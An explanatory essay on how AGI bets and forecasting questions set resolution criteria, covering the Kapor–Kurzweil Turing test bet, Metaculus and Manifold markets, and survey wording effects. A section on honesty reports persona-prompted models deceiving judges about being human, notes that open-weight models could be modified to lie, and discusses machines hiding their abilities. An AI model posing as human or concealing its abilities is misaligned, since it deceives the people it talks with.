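# How AGI Bets and Forecasting Questions Define When a Milestone Has Been Met

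## What a resolution criterion is and how it can fail

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build one. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists and 3.9% said nobody can build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel expects it in 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Some of this spread comes from different expectations about the technology and some from different meanings of "AGI", but the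 dates alone don't show how much comes from each.

One remedy is a bet or a forecasting question, in which the people involved agree in advance on a resolution criterion, a text that specifies what evidence will settle the matter and how. Later, somebody issues the resolution, an official ruling of yes, no, a date, or "ambiguous". In practice, the criterion works as a definition of AGI, even if the people who wrote it originally meant something else by the word.

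The usual argument for doing this is accountability. Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002), in *Wanna Bet?*, the *Wired* feature that launched the public betting register Long Bets, complained that predictions carry no consequences, that people rarely revisit them, and that forecasters take credit for the few that come true. A stake adds a consequence, and drafting the bet makes both sides think harder about the prediction. Kevin Kelly, one of the register's founders, wrote there that his own $1,000 bet on the collapse of civilisation had forced him and his opponent to refine what they believed. A written forecast can also be scored later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most groups had expected too little, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical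 events) most of all. In March 2025 Todd had himself written down what a continued trend would mean for the end of 2026, and his projection was also too slow. Without specific numbers, he could have interpreted the outcome almost any way he liked.

A bet usually has two parties, who know each other's position and negotiate the wording. The original Long Bets rules set a minimum stake of $1,000 and a minimum period of two years, with even odds and no partial wins. The foundation that ran Long Bets helped with the wording. When the bet ended, it asked the bettors whether they agreed on the outcome, and ruled only if they did not.

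On a forecasting platform, thousands of strangers have to be able to understand the resolution criterion. Metaculus users stake no money. They submit probabilities or a distribution over dates, and the site scores their accuracy after its staff resolve the question. Manifold runs play-money markets, and the user who created a question normally resolves it. Kalshi and Polymarket run real-money markets, where a contract pays a fixed sum if the event happens and its price serves as a rough probability. Kalshi is a federally regulated American exchange and determines outcomes itself under its published rules. Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency, and disputed outcomes can go to a vote by holders of a particular digital token.

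These differences matter most when the wording is bad. Two friends can settle by goodwill. In the early 1980s the theorist Frank Shu bet the observer George Djorgovski that by 2001 theorists would have determined several cosmological constants so precisely that observers would merely confirm them. The bet didn't define how precise that was, but Shu conceded anyway and paid in wine instead of the 100 gallons of petrol he owed. A trader who has never met whoever wrote the contract has only the text to go on, and if it favours his side he has a financial reason to insist on it.

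### The parts of a criterion

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question illustrates most of the parts of a resolution criterion. The event, or what has to happen, is that a commercially available AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the standard stays the same if workers improve. Each of these clauses is a choice, and a forecaster who would say 2050 with the cost clause might give an earlier date without it.

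A forecast date probably depends most on whether the question asks what AI could do or what people use it for. A question about "AI doing most office work" could mean either. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts the two separately. He gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, but only even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years after that.

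A criterion also needs a rule on what evidence counts. It might accept a developer's own announcement or require a public test by outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves the weighing of evidence to its adjudicator, the person or body that rules on whether the criterion is met. The adjudicator is the panel, and the forecast is about whether more than half of its members will agree that AGI exists. If that has not happened by 2100, the answer is no. With a deadline that distant, the adjudicator must be one that will still exist when it arrives. Jay Olshansky and Steven Austad, two researchers on ageing, have a bet about the maximum human lifespan that runs to 2150, and they arranged for a panel to rule on it because neither expects to be alive then.

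A resolution criterion also needs a rule for amendments, because someone will notice an ambiguity after people have staked money or reputation on the text. In a two-person bet, both sides can agree on a fix. On a platform, an edit changes the meaning of forecasts that other people have already made, but leaving the ambiguity alone may be no fairer.

Question writers most easily forget to specify what happens if a named source disappears. One Manifold market is on whether the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research project AI Impacts, will put the 50% date for full automation of labour later than 2080. Its resolution depends entirely on that survey. The market's creator expected a survey in 2024 but wrote that he was not certain there would be one. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. A market that closed between those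 dates would have needed a rule on whether "next" meant the next survey conducted or the next one published. Records of bets can also disappear. Bell Labs employees kept a book of their bets for decades, but it vanished in 1990 and nobody had a copy.

### Operational definitions and the clairvoyant

The idea behind resolution criteria is older than AI. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people apply it. On his view, length is what people measure by laying a ruler along an object. Astronomers cannot lay rulers to the stars, so the distance they compute from light is strictly a different concept with the same name. Philosophers now call a definition operational if it defines a concept by the procedure that tests for it. On Bridgman's strict view, two bets on "AGI" with different tests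 are bets on different things.

Few question writers go that far. Most treat the test as a measurable proxy for the capability they care about, and they accept that a system's result may not show whether it has that capability.

Forecasters check their wording with the clairvoyance test, which goes back to the decision analyst Ronald Howard. The imagined clairvoyant knows every future fact, including every test score and press release, but cannot read the question writer's mind. A question passes if the clairvoyant could settle it without asking what was meant. Physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center once bet on whether, by 1990, it would be "well accepted" that a certain kind of Higgs particle does not exist. A clairvoyant would have to ask whose acceptance counted and how much of it was enough.

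The Forecasting Research Institute's question does better because it depends on whether a majority of a panel agrees. But each panelist still has to decide whether a system beats the professionals in *every* non-physical occupation, so a forecaster has to predict the panelists' judgment as well as what the machines will be able to do.

### Ways of failing

A false positive occurs when the criterion is met but the capability is absent. An impressive release might lead the panel to vote yes too soon. A false negative occurs when the capability exists but the criterion is not met. Under the same question, for example, a system that beat every professional but cost ten times as much as their labour would not count. Neither would a system that its developer kept for internal use, because it would not be commercially available, no matter how much it changed the developer's own work.

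Training to the test produces false positives. Once a criterion names a test, developers can practise on similar material until the score rises, with little gain in the broader ability that the score was supposed to indicate. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. This can happen without anyone cheating. A test that is a good proxy when someone writes it into a bet can be a poor one five years later, partly because it has become well known.

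A lapsed source is a prize, test or organisation that a criterion names but that no longer exists or no longer reports results. The lapse is not evidence about whether machines have reached the milestone, but the adjudicator must still find a substitute or annul the question. If the question is annulled, people who forecast carefully lose their score for an administrative reason.

Sometimes an event meets a criterion's wording but not what the parties meant by it, or the reverse. In 1991 Stephen Hawking bet Kip Thorne that a naked singularity, a point of infinite density outside any black hole, could not exist. According to Baer and colleagues, he reluctantly conceded in 1997 after Matthew Choptuik showed mathematically that one was possible. Hawking had lost on the words "could not exist", but nobody had seen a naked singularity in space, so someone who took the bet to be about what the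 universe actually contains could fairly have called it open. An adjudicator who follows the wording rewards careful readers and may certify something silly. One who follows the parties' intent has to guess at it, and the losing side will say the rules changed.

### Precision against relevance

Tighter wording fixes vagueness, but it can make a question less relevant. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran some of the largest forecasting tournaments, has described this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that anyone can score unambiguously tend not to be the ones people most want answered.

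In 1980, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made a precise bet on whether the prices of five metals would rise over ten years. The prices fell by almost half, and Simon won without any argument about the wording. But the bet only partly settled their larger disagreement about whether humanity was running out of resources, because metal prices also depend on recessions and the cost of mining.

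At the other end is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", a milestone from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think it likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. This is about as relevant as a milestone can be, since it marks when people are no longer necessary for AI research. But no company will ever face exactly that choice, so even the clairvoyant, who knows everything that will happen, has to work out what a company would have preferred.

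Milestones like these, which people expect to recognize when they see them, are useful for planning but poor for settling bets. Question writers who want a milestone to partly serve both purposes commonly use one of two methods. They can require a system to pass several precise tests, as the best-known AGI questions on Metaculus do, or they can ask a panel to judge whether a vaguely defined event has happened. Each added test makes it more likely that at least one will lapse or become outdated, and a panel brings back the discretion that precise wording was meant to remove.

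People often argue publicly about AGI timelines without defining the milestone. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of how forecasters revised their views in late 2026, includes the heading "Time Until What?" because people who compare timelines are often talking about different milestones.

### How far wording moves a forecast

AI Impacts has measured how large the effect can be. Its surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues deliberately ask in two ways when machines will surpass people at everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round. One question defined "high-level machine intelligence" as arriving when unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other defined "full automation of labor" as arriving when the same holds for every occupation. Both questions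 included an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A random subset of 1,714 people answered the question about tasks, and a different random subset of 774 answered the one about occupations, so the comparison is between similar groups, not between two answers from the same person.

The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
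|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The Manifold market quotes the 2016 date for occupations. The 2024 figures, the latest available, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026); AI Impacts' own page on that round is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 figures were more than 18 months old when published, and only 10% of the researchers invited had replied, so they are a weak guide to what the field thinks now, though that matters less for the effect of wording.

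In all four rounds, respondents put the 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation decades later than the 50% date for every task. These answers are inconsistent if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, because machines that can do every task can then do every occupation. The probability that machines can do every occupation by a given year must therefore be at least the probability that they can do every task by that year, so the 50% date for occupations should be the same or earlier.

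Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. They note that people may not see occupations as bundles of tasks. Only the task question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents answered the occupation question after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, and had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think about obstacles. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or considered when jobs would be automated rather than when they could be, despite the instruction to consider feasibility. I suspect none of these alone could explain a gap of half a century or more, but the survey can't separate their effects.

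The form of the question affects forecasts even when the event is the same. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second, although the definition was the same. Some of the gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations may also come from something other than the definitions.

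The survey questions were drafted carefully. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey's lead describes asking test respondents to think aloud about what each question meant, and deliberately keeping several framings because answers in earlier rounds had depended on them. It is less clear how far this result carries over to bets, because survey respondents answer quickly and lose nothing by misreading, while a trader with money at stake has a reason to study the text.

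AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single median year. It pools the two questions and reports a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. A summary can merge the definitions this way, but the terms of a bet have to specify one. The creator of the Manifold market wrote that high-level machine intelligence "arguably means roughly the same thing" as full automation of labour, then asked whether the date for full automation would fall after 2080. The answer is yes based on the 2024 survey, which gave 2098. If he had asked about high-level machine intelligence instead, the answer would be no, because the same survey gave 2042.

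## The Kapor–Kurzweil bet and later Turing test criteria

The first bet on the Long Bets register, made in 2002, is still open. Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about future technology, took the other side, for a stake of $20,000. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in a 1950 paper, judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Turing did not specify most of the procedure, so Kapor and Kurzweil had to write one that other people could still follow in 2029.

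### The rules

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), which Kurzweil drafted in consultation with Kapor, describes a test with one computer and three human foils, with whom the judges compare the machine. Three judges each interview all four candidates by instant message for two hours per candidate, for a total of 24 hours. The foils and the computer all try to seem as human as possible, and none has to tell the truth about their history.

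Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). At least two of the three judges must label the computer human. Its median rank must also equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins, even if nobody runs the test.

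A committee of three organises the interviews. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their designees, take two of the seats and choose a third member to represent a "middle ground" position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which runs Long Bets, chooses the third member. The committee picks the judges and foils "using its best judgment". Neither group needs any expertise, and the only condition is that the judges shouldn't know the foils personally or by reputation. Kurzweil's member would presumably accept ordinary judges, while Kapor's would want people who know how chatbots fail, so the third member may decide how hard the test is.

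The rules also define "human". Judges and foils must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, whether through an implant or an external computer. This is clearly meant to stop judges from asking another AI for help, but taken literally, it could exclude much of the population. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test for which researchers in Finland recruited 66 volunteers, 55 of whom used language models at least once a month.

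Kurzweil, any other committee member or Long Now can call a session, and whoever calls it chooses the computer. Before 2029, a committee member who calls one must also pay for it or raise the money. Long Now can refuse to conduct more than two of these early sessions if the work becomes excessive. The rules mention a final session in 2029, but they don't specify who pays for it or require anyone to call it. A session has at least three trials, each taking 24 hours of judges' time and 18 hours of foils' time, so it needs at least 126 hours of work from the participants alone.

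Kapor and Kurzweil can amend the rules by agreement, and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable. The rules can be changed only if they are inconsistent, unfair, infeasible, or contrary to Turing's intent of determining whether a machine has human-level intelligence. The bet's page had the same terms in April 2026 as in 2002.

### What each man argued

In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor's argument starts from how much a conversation can cover. A judge can ask about art, science, personal history, or what something smells like, and can ask the candidate to connect any of these. Kapor argued that a computer has no body, senses or feelings, so it has no experiences of its own to draw on. Kurzweil expected machines to learn largely by reading, but Kapor thought that most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit and has never been written down. He concluded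 that a machine that had read a whole library would still have gaps, and that a smart, determined judge would find them. He also pointed to the field's record of over-optimism, including the boom and bust in expert systems in the 1980s.

Kurzweil argued that written language is rich enough to represent human-level thinking. If the judge is competent, he wrote, "no set of tricks or simpler algorithms" would get a machine through a properly designed test without human-level intelligence. He estimated that the brain performs about 20 million billion operations per second and expected conventional chips to match that before 2020. He expected the software to come from scanning the brain in detail, working out how each region processes information, and educating the resulting system much faster than anyone can educate a child. He agreed with Kapor that responding appropriately to emotion is the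 hardest part, but saw it as another brain function that machines could copy.

Neither man foresaw how developers would build language models. The models learned mostly from text, which Kapor thought could not be enough, and nobody had to reverse-engineer a brain to build them. The bet depends only on how the machine performs, not on how it was built. Both arguments also assume a skilled judge, which matters because the rules don't require one.

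### What the rules demand

Suppose a machine imitates people so well that judges can only guess. Each judge labels it human with the same probability, q, as they would a real person. If the three judges decide independently, the probability that at least two label it human is 3q²(1−q) + q³, which is 0.50 if q is 0.5 and 0.78 if q is 0.7. q depends on how suspicious the judges are. If each judge knows that exactly one of the four candidates is a machine, and labels exactly one as a machine, they will pick a perfect mimic a quarter of the time, so q is 0.75 and the probability is 0.84.

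The requirement on ranks is harder to meet. Only one candidate can have a median rank of 4, so the computer meets the requirement if at least two of the three judges put it in their top two. A computer that judges cannot distinguish from a person has a 1/2 chance of this. It can also pass with a median rank of 2 if enough foils do no better, which raises its chance of meeting the requirement to 9/16, or about 0.56. If each judge also gives the lowest rank to the one candidate they label a machine, any computer that passes on ranks also passes on labels. The chance of passing a trial is then 0.56, so even such a computer would fail almost half the time.

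A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how to combine the results. A machine with a 50% chance of passing each trial would have a 12.5% chance of passing a three-trial session if it had to pass every trial, 50% if it needed a majority, and 87.5% if one pass were enough. A machine with a 20% chance per trial would have less than a 1% chance under the strictest reading and 49% under the loosest. These figures assume that the trials are independent, but one panel's successful question might also occur to the next panel, so the results would probably be more alike.

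The wording slightly favours the loosest reading, that passing one trial is enough. It defines passing the Turing test by the labels and ranks that three judges give after one set of interviews, and Kurzweil wins if a computer passes "as described above". Kapor could reply that nobody would require three trials if one pass were enough. The committee can write the detailed procedure, so it would have to decide which reading applies, ideally before anyone has seen the results.

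Kurzweil can also try more than once, because he needs only one success before the deadline. If he failed in 2027, he could call another session in 2028, provided he could pay for it. If winning a session required passing a majority of its trials, and the machine passed each trial half the time, three independent sessions would give him an 87.5% chance of at least one win.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. Goostman had twice come second in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for odd grammar and limited knowledge. After five-minute conversations, 33% of the judges thought it was human. The organisers had set the threshold at 30%, based on the prediction in Turing's paper that within about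 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

Kurzweil had the most to gain from the announcement but rejected it, as Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported. *Kurzweil does not accept victory* (2014) reproduces part of his statement, published two days after the university's. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript to show how poorly the program did and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

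His refusal is good evidence of how both parties understood the bet, since he was arguing against his own side. It also avoided an awkward result, because a program with a one-in-three chance of being labelled human by each judge, as at Reading, would get at least two of three labels in about 26% of trials. It would manage this at least once in three trials about 59% of the time. The requirement on ranks and the longer interviews would probably stop a program like Goostman, but the labels alone, from so small a panel, might not.

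Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, interviewed the Goostman program in 2014. He found that it changed the subject, asked questions back or made jokes whenever it couldn't handle a question, which was most of the time. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he recalls predicting at the time that the program would contribute nothing lasting to AI, and says that it hasn't.

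### GPT-4.5 and the human it beat

Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen made a much stronger claim in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in May 2026. An earlier version had circulated since 2025. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for five minutes. The judge knew that exactly one of the two was human and had to pick which. Jones and Bergen ran the experiment on 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays participants in research.

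Some of the AI systems got only a short instruction saying they were in a Turing test. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human*, the persona prompt told the model to make typos, skip punctuation and be bad at maths. As a baseline, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that works by matching keywords.

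The published version adds a replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. The replication's results appear in Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The table shows how often judges chose each system over the real person.

| System | Persona | Minutes | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 | 56% |
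| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 | 17% |

The design deals with one weakness of the Reading contest. Each judge compares the machine directly with a person, so a judge who is generous to everyone gives the machine no advantage. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if judges do no better than chance, meaning they pick it as the human at least half the time. The low scores for ELIZA show that most judges were paying attention.

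If the judges had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have chosen it as the human about 50% of the time. They chose it more often than that because they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A judge who had reversed every choice would have been right 73% of the time. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a forecasting market about a high-quality Turing test, similarly noted that a judge can always hold the AI to 50% by choosing at random. Ordinary judges took typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, but judges who knew how people prompt these models might learn to treat those signs with suspicion.

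Marcus thinks the researchers set the bar too low, and credits Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, with quickly pointing out that the paper is less convincing when read in detail. Marcus argues that fooling many people for a few minutes doesn't show that a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. He also says that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona. This is true of GPT-4o, which lost by only two percentage points, but GPT-4.5 without a persona beat ELIZA by 13.

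His deeper objection is that the test measures human gullibility, so even a stricter version would not impress him. He would prefer a "comprehension challenge", in which a system watches a television programme it has never seen and answers questions about it. He estimates that a proper one might cost $25 million or $50 million, because people would have to keep writing new questions, and scoring the answers would take even more work. Bergen partly agrees with him. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, he says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", because the models passed by making human-looking mistakes rather than by reasoning well.

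The terms of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet allow the persona, since whoever calls a session provides the computer, presumably including its prompt. The larger difference is time. A judge who splits five minutes between two conversations spends about two and a half minutes on each, whereas the bet's judges would spend 120 minutes with each candidate. Even the 15-minute replication allows only about a sixteenth of that time per candidate.

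### Longer conversations and better judges

Nobody has yet published a test that comes close to the bet's conditions. The 15-minute replication is the longest of the recent experiments, and it doesn't clearly show how extra time affects scores. LLaMa scored 56% at both five and 15 minutes. GPT-5 scored lower at 15 minutes than GPT-4.5 did at five, but these are different models, so the extra time may not be the reason. Two hours of questions might still expose problems that 15 minutes does not, such as a model contradicting its invented life story. Kurzweil warned in 2002 that most people can't make up a full, consistent personal history.

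*Cultural Competence in Context* also claims a pass, for OpenAI models tested in Finnish, which has far fewer speakers than English. Judges saw both candidates' answers to each question side by side and had to complete at least three rounds before deciding. Only 36 people finished the experiment. It is some evidence that the result does not depend on English, but the exchanges were again short and the judges untrained.

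Dolan leaves comparing computer scientists with the general public as judges to future research. Knowledge may help. The undergraduates in San Diego did slightly better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about their campus. In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter who tried the researchers' public website says he identified the human in two questions. He asked how many words were in his own sentence, and the AI counted wrong and then insisted that it had recounted. This is one anecdote about an unknown model, and such questions stop working as models improve.

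AI judges can often find clues in text that ordinary people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of text dialogues and asked which one was between two humans. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 76%, where guessing would give 50%. The bet's definition of a human bars judges from using such a tool, but a human judge could study beforehand which clues these models use.

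The choice of text also helps the machine. Turing and the two bettors chose typed messages so that a machine's appearance and voice would not count against it. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogue systems, human evaluators correctly identified about 73% of the dialogues, while AI judges averaged 45% and the best reached 63%. The same bet conducted in speech would probably be much harder to win.

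### Machines that are honest or know too much

Some people who follow the bet think Kurzweil could lose even if machines become more intelligent than people. To pass, a computer has to claim to be human for hours and invent a life to match. One Manifold trader argued that no company will ever train an AI to lie this well, in which case Kurzweil would lose under the rules. Another trader, on a related market, expected AI to pass any test of this kind a year or two after AGI arrives, because the big developers are trying to stop their models from deceiving people.

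Jones and Bergen's results weaken this argument. Nobody trained GPT-4.5 to win Turing tests; the researchers only told it what kind of person to be, and it complied. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones said, adding that they seem to be very good at it. A developer could train later models to refuse, but Kurzweil can choose the computer, and anyone can download and modify a model like LLaMa, whose weights Meta has published. Finding a system that will lie seems easier than finding one that can keep a lie consistent for two hours at a time.

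A related complaint is that a machine might fail by being too capable, for example by answering a hard question instantly. Someone suggested on Manifold that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because an AI was not "dumb enough". The trader who reported this disagreed, since Kapor's original argument is specifically about how hard it is to imitate a person precisely. Kurzweil's argument supports the same reading, because he acknowledged that the machine would have to use a fictional history and that this made its task harder than that of the human foils. Turing also anticipated the problem in his 1950 paper, which includes a sample dialogue where the machine pauses for about 30 seconds over an addition and then gets it wrong.

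A machine that can't hide its abilities would lose fairly under the rules, but for anyone who treats the bet as a test for AGI, this would be a false negative. Kurzweil could try to amend the rules on the permitted ground that they conflict with Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence. He would need Kapor's agreement, and Kapor would have little reason to give it. Kapor could also concede if he came to believe that machines had the ability and were only being honest about what they are.

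### A "long, informed, adversarial" test

In the Metaculus question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who has written several forecasting questions about AGI, tried to define a test that only a very capable system could pass. When he announced it, he defined "long" to mean that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means the judges and foils all have an expert-level understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means the judges and foils are all trying to make the AI lose.

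| | Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Metaculus question |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three; no expertise required | Any number; all experts on current AI |
| Foils | Three; strangers to the judges | Any number; all experts on current AI |
| Conversation | Two hours for each judge with each candidate, by text | At least two consecutive hours with the judges; any medium that allows language |
| Pass mark | Two of three judges label the AI human, and its median rank matches or beats two of three foils | Half the judges rate the AI more human than 20% of the foils |
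| Who may run the test | A committee that the bettors and Long Now appoint | Anyone, if a credible document reports it |
| Deadline | End of 2029 | 2100 |

Barnett's question is stricter about who takes part, requiring both the judges and the human foils to be experts. An expert judge knows which questions tend to expose a model, and an expert foil knows what is hard for a model to fake. This prevents judges from relying on small talk, as many did in San Diego.

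His pass mark is laxer. In his example, which has five foils, the AI passes if at least half of the expert judges guess that one of the humans is the impostor. The AI would therefore pass even if the judges identified it half the time, three times as often as they would by guessing at random among the six participants. With three judges, a perfect mimic would pass about 93% of the time, compared with 56% for one trial of the bet. The two-hour requirement may be laxer too, because the wording doesn't clearly require two hours with each judge.

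A lenient pass mark is defensible when the judges are this good, because a truly humanlike machine is then less likely to fail through bad luck. But it also means that passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. A machine could fool three ordinary people under the bet and fail against experts, or it could beat one expert foil in five and still rank too low to win the bet for Kurzweil.

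In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the median date for such a test at March 2029, and gave a 25% chance of it happening by August 2026. By October the median had moved to May 2029. These dates depend both on the technology and on somebody assembling a panel of experts for long interviews, which the question has no committee or fund to arrange.

### Why forecasts on the same bet differ

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the Kapor–Kurzweil test before 2030 (Barnett, 2020). Three months earlier, the Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%.

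Part of the gap may come from what people thought they were forecasting. The Manifold market resolves to yes only if Long Now announces that Kurzweil has won, and its creator added that no other Turing test will count. For that to happen, an AI has to be good enough, the committee has to form and agree on how to combine the trials, and someone has to run a session. The Metaculus question's title is about whether an AI will "complete" the bet's test, which makes it easier to think mainly about the technology. If there were an 85% chance that an AI could pass and a 70% chance that everything else would go smoothly, the overall chance would be about 60%. Moderate doubt about the administration would therefore be enough to explain the whole difference, though this doesn't prove that traders reasoned that way.

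Incentives may also matter. A Manifold trader who believed the 85% figure could buy at 60% and expect a return of about 42% in play money. But the money would be tied up until the end of 2029, making the return roughly 8% a year, while other markets pay out within weeks. Metaculus forecasters stake nothing, so they don't have this reason to leave a probability uncorrected when they think it is wrong, but they also lose nothing by letting an old forecast stand. The two sites also have different users, and the Manifold market had far fewer traders than the 525 forecasters on Metaculus.

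Long Now's role is hard to assess because it has no precedent. Most bets on the register can be settled by looking up a fact, but this one requires an experiment. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* examined the register as a prediction market and called it dysfunctional, poorly structured, and not even a good way to raise money for charity. Long Bets donates the stakes to charity, so the winner gets no money. In this bet, the stakes would go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. This arrangement provides little financial incentive to organise and pay for 126 hours of interviews. It may also make a quarrel over the wording less likely, because neither man would personally profit from one.

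In April 2026, the bet's page showed no winner and no record of a test session. Kurzweil has until the end of 2029. One trader on *AGI When?* thought the most likely resolution was for one of the men to concede without a test.

### Manifold's AGI clock and the markets without an owner

Manifold used *AGI When?* to run a large countdown clock on its AI page. The market resolves to the year in which an AI exists that is "capable of passing" a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. Its criteria are still a draft and refer traders to both Barnett's question and the Kapor–Kurzweil rules, which differ in the ways described above. Because the AI only has to be capable of passing, the market could resolve without anyone holding a test, and someone would then have to judge whether the AI would have passed one.

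The clock also shows how a date can depend on the choice of average. One trader noticed that the headline date was 2031 even though the market gave a 62% chance to 2025–2029, so the median had to be 2029 or earlier. Another explained that the site was showing the mean. A small chance of very late dates pulls a mean upwards, and this mean was inexact because the market groups together all dates from 2049 onwards.

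In early 2025 some traders wanted to use this market to settle others. The user who created *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and a series of sister markets that ran to 2048 had deleted their account. The markets described AGI as a system that could in theory do any intellectual work a person can, and that learns quickly and from experience. They required only that someone create such a system and announce it publicly. With the author gone, nobody could explain what counted as learning quickly or from experience. A moderator proposed that the whole series follow the clock's market.

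Many traders objected. Some had bought shares because the description did not mention a Turing test. One said that learning from experience was the best part of the definition, and that mirroring the other market would remove it. Another predicted that a rigorous test would produce many false positives and false negatives as AI approached AGI, with judges asking trick questions that future systems could answer and many real people would fail. A third pointed out that nobody might bother to run the test even if an AI was clearly intelligent enough, so traders would really be betting on whether someone would organise one.

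The moderator replied that passing a long, informed, adversarial test was necessary for AGI, even if it wasn't sufficient. He also suggested another standard, that an AI can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, at least as well as a person. He disclosed that he was betting heavily on "no" and would benefit from strict criteria. One trader wanted the decision left to moderators who held no position. Annulling the markets was unpopular too, because it would take back profits people had made years earlier.

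Kapor and Kurzweil agreed that if either of them becomes unavailable, Long Now will appoint someone who best represents his views, using the essay he wrote in 2002 as a guide. They made no plan for Long Now itself becoming unavailable.

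## Metaculus's two composite AGI questions

A Turing test covers only one skill. In January 2020, Metaculus opened a question with a composite criterion, which requires a single AI system to pass a Turing test and three other tests. That August, it opened a harder question with a different set of four tests. Forecasters call these the weak question (number 3479) and the strong question (number 5121). People often quote the forecasts on both questions as dates for AGI, usually without mentioning the tests. As of late October 2026, Metaculus had resolved neither question.

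### What the weak question requires

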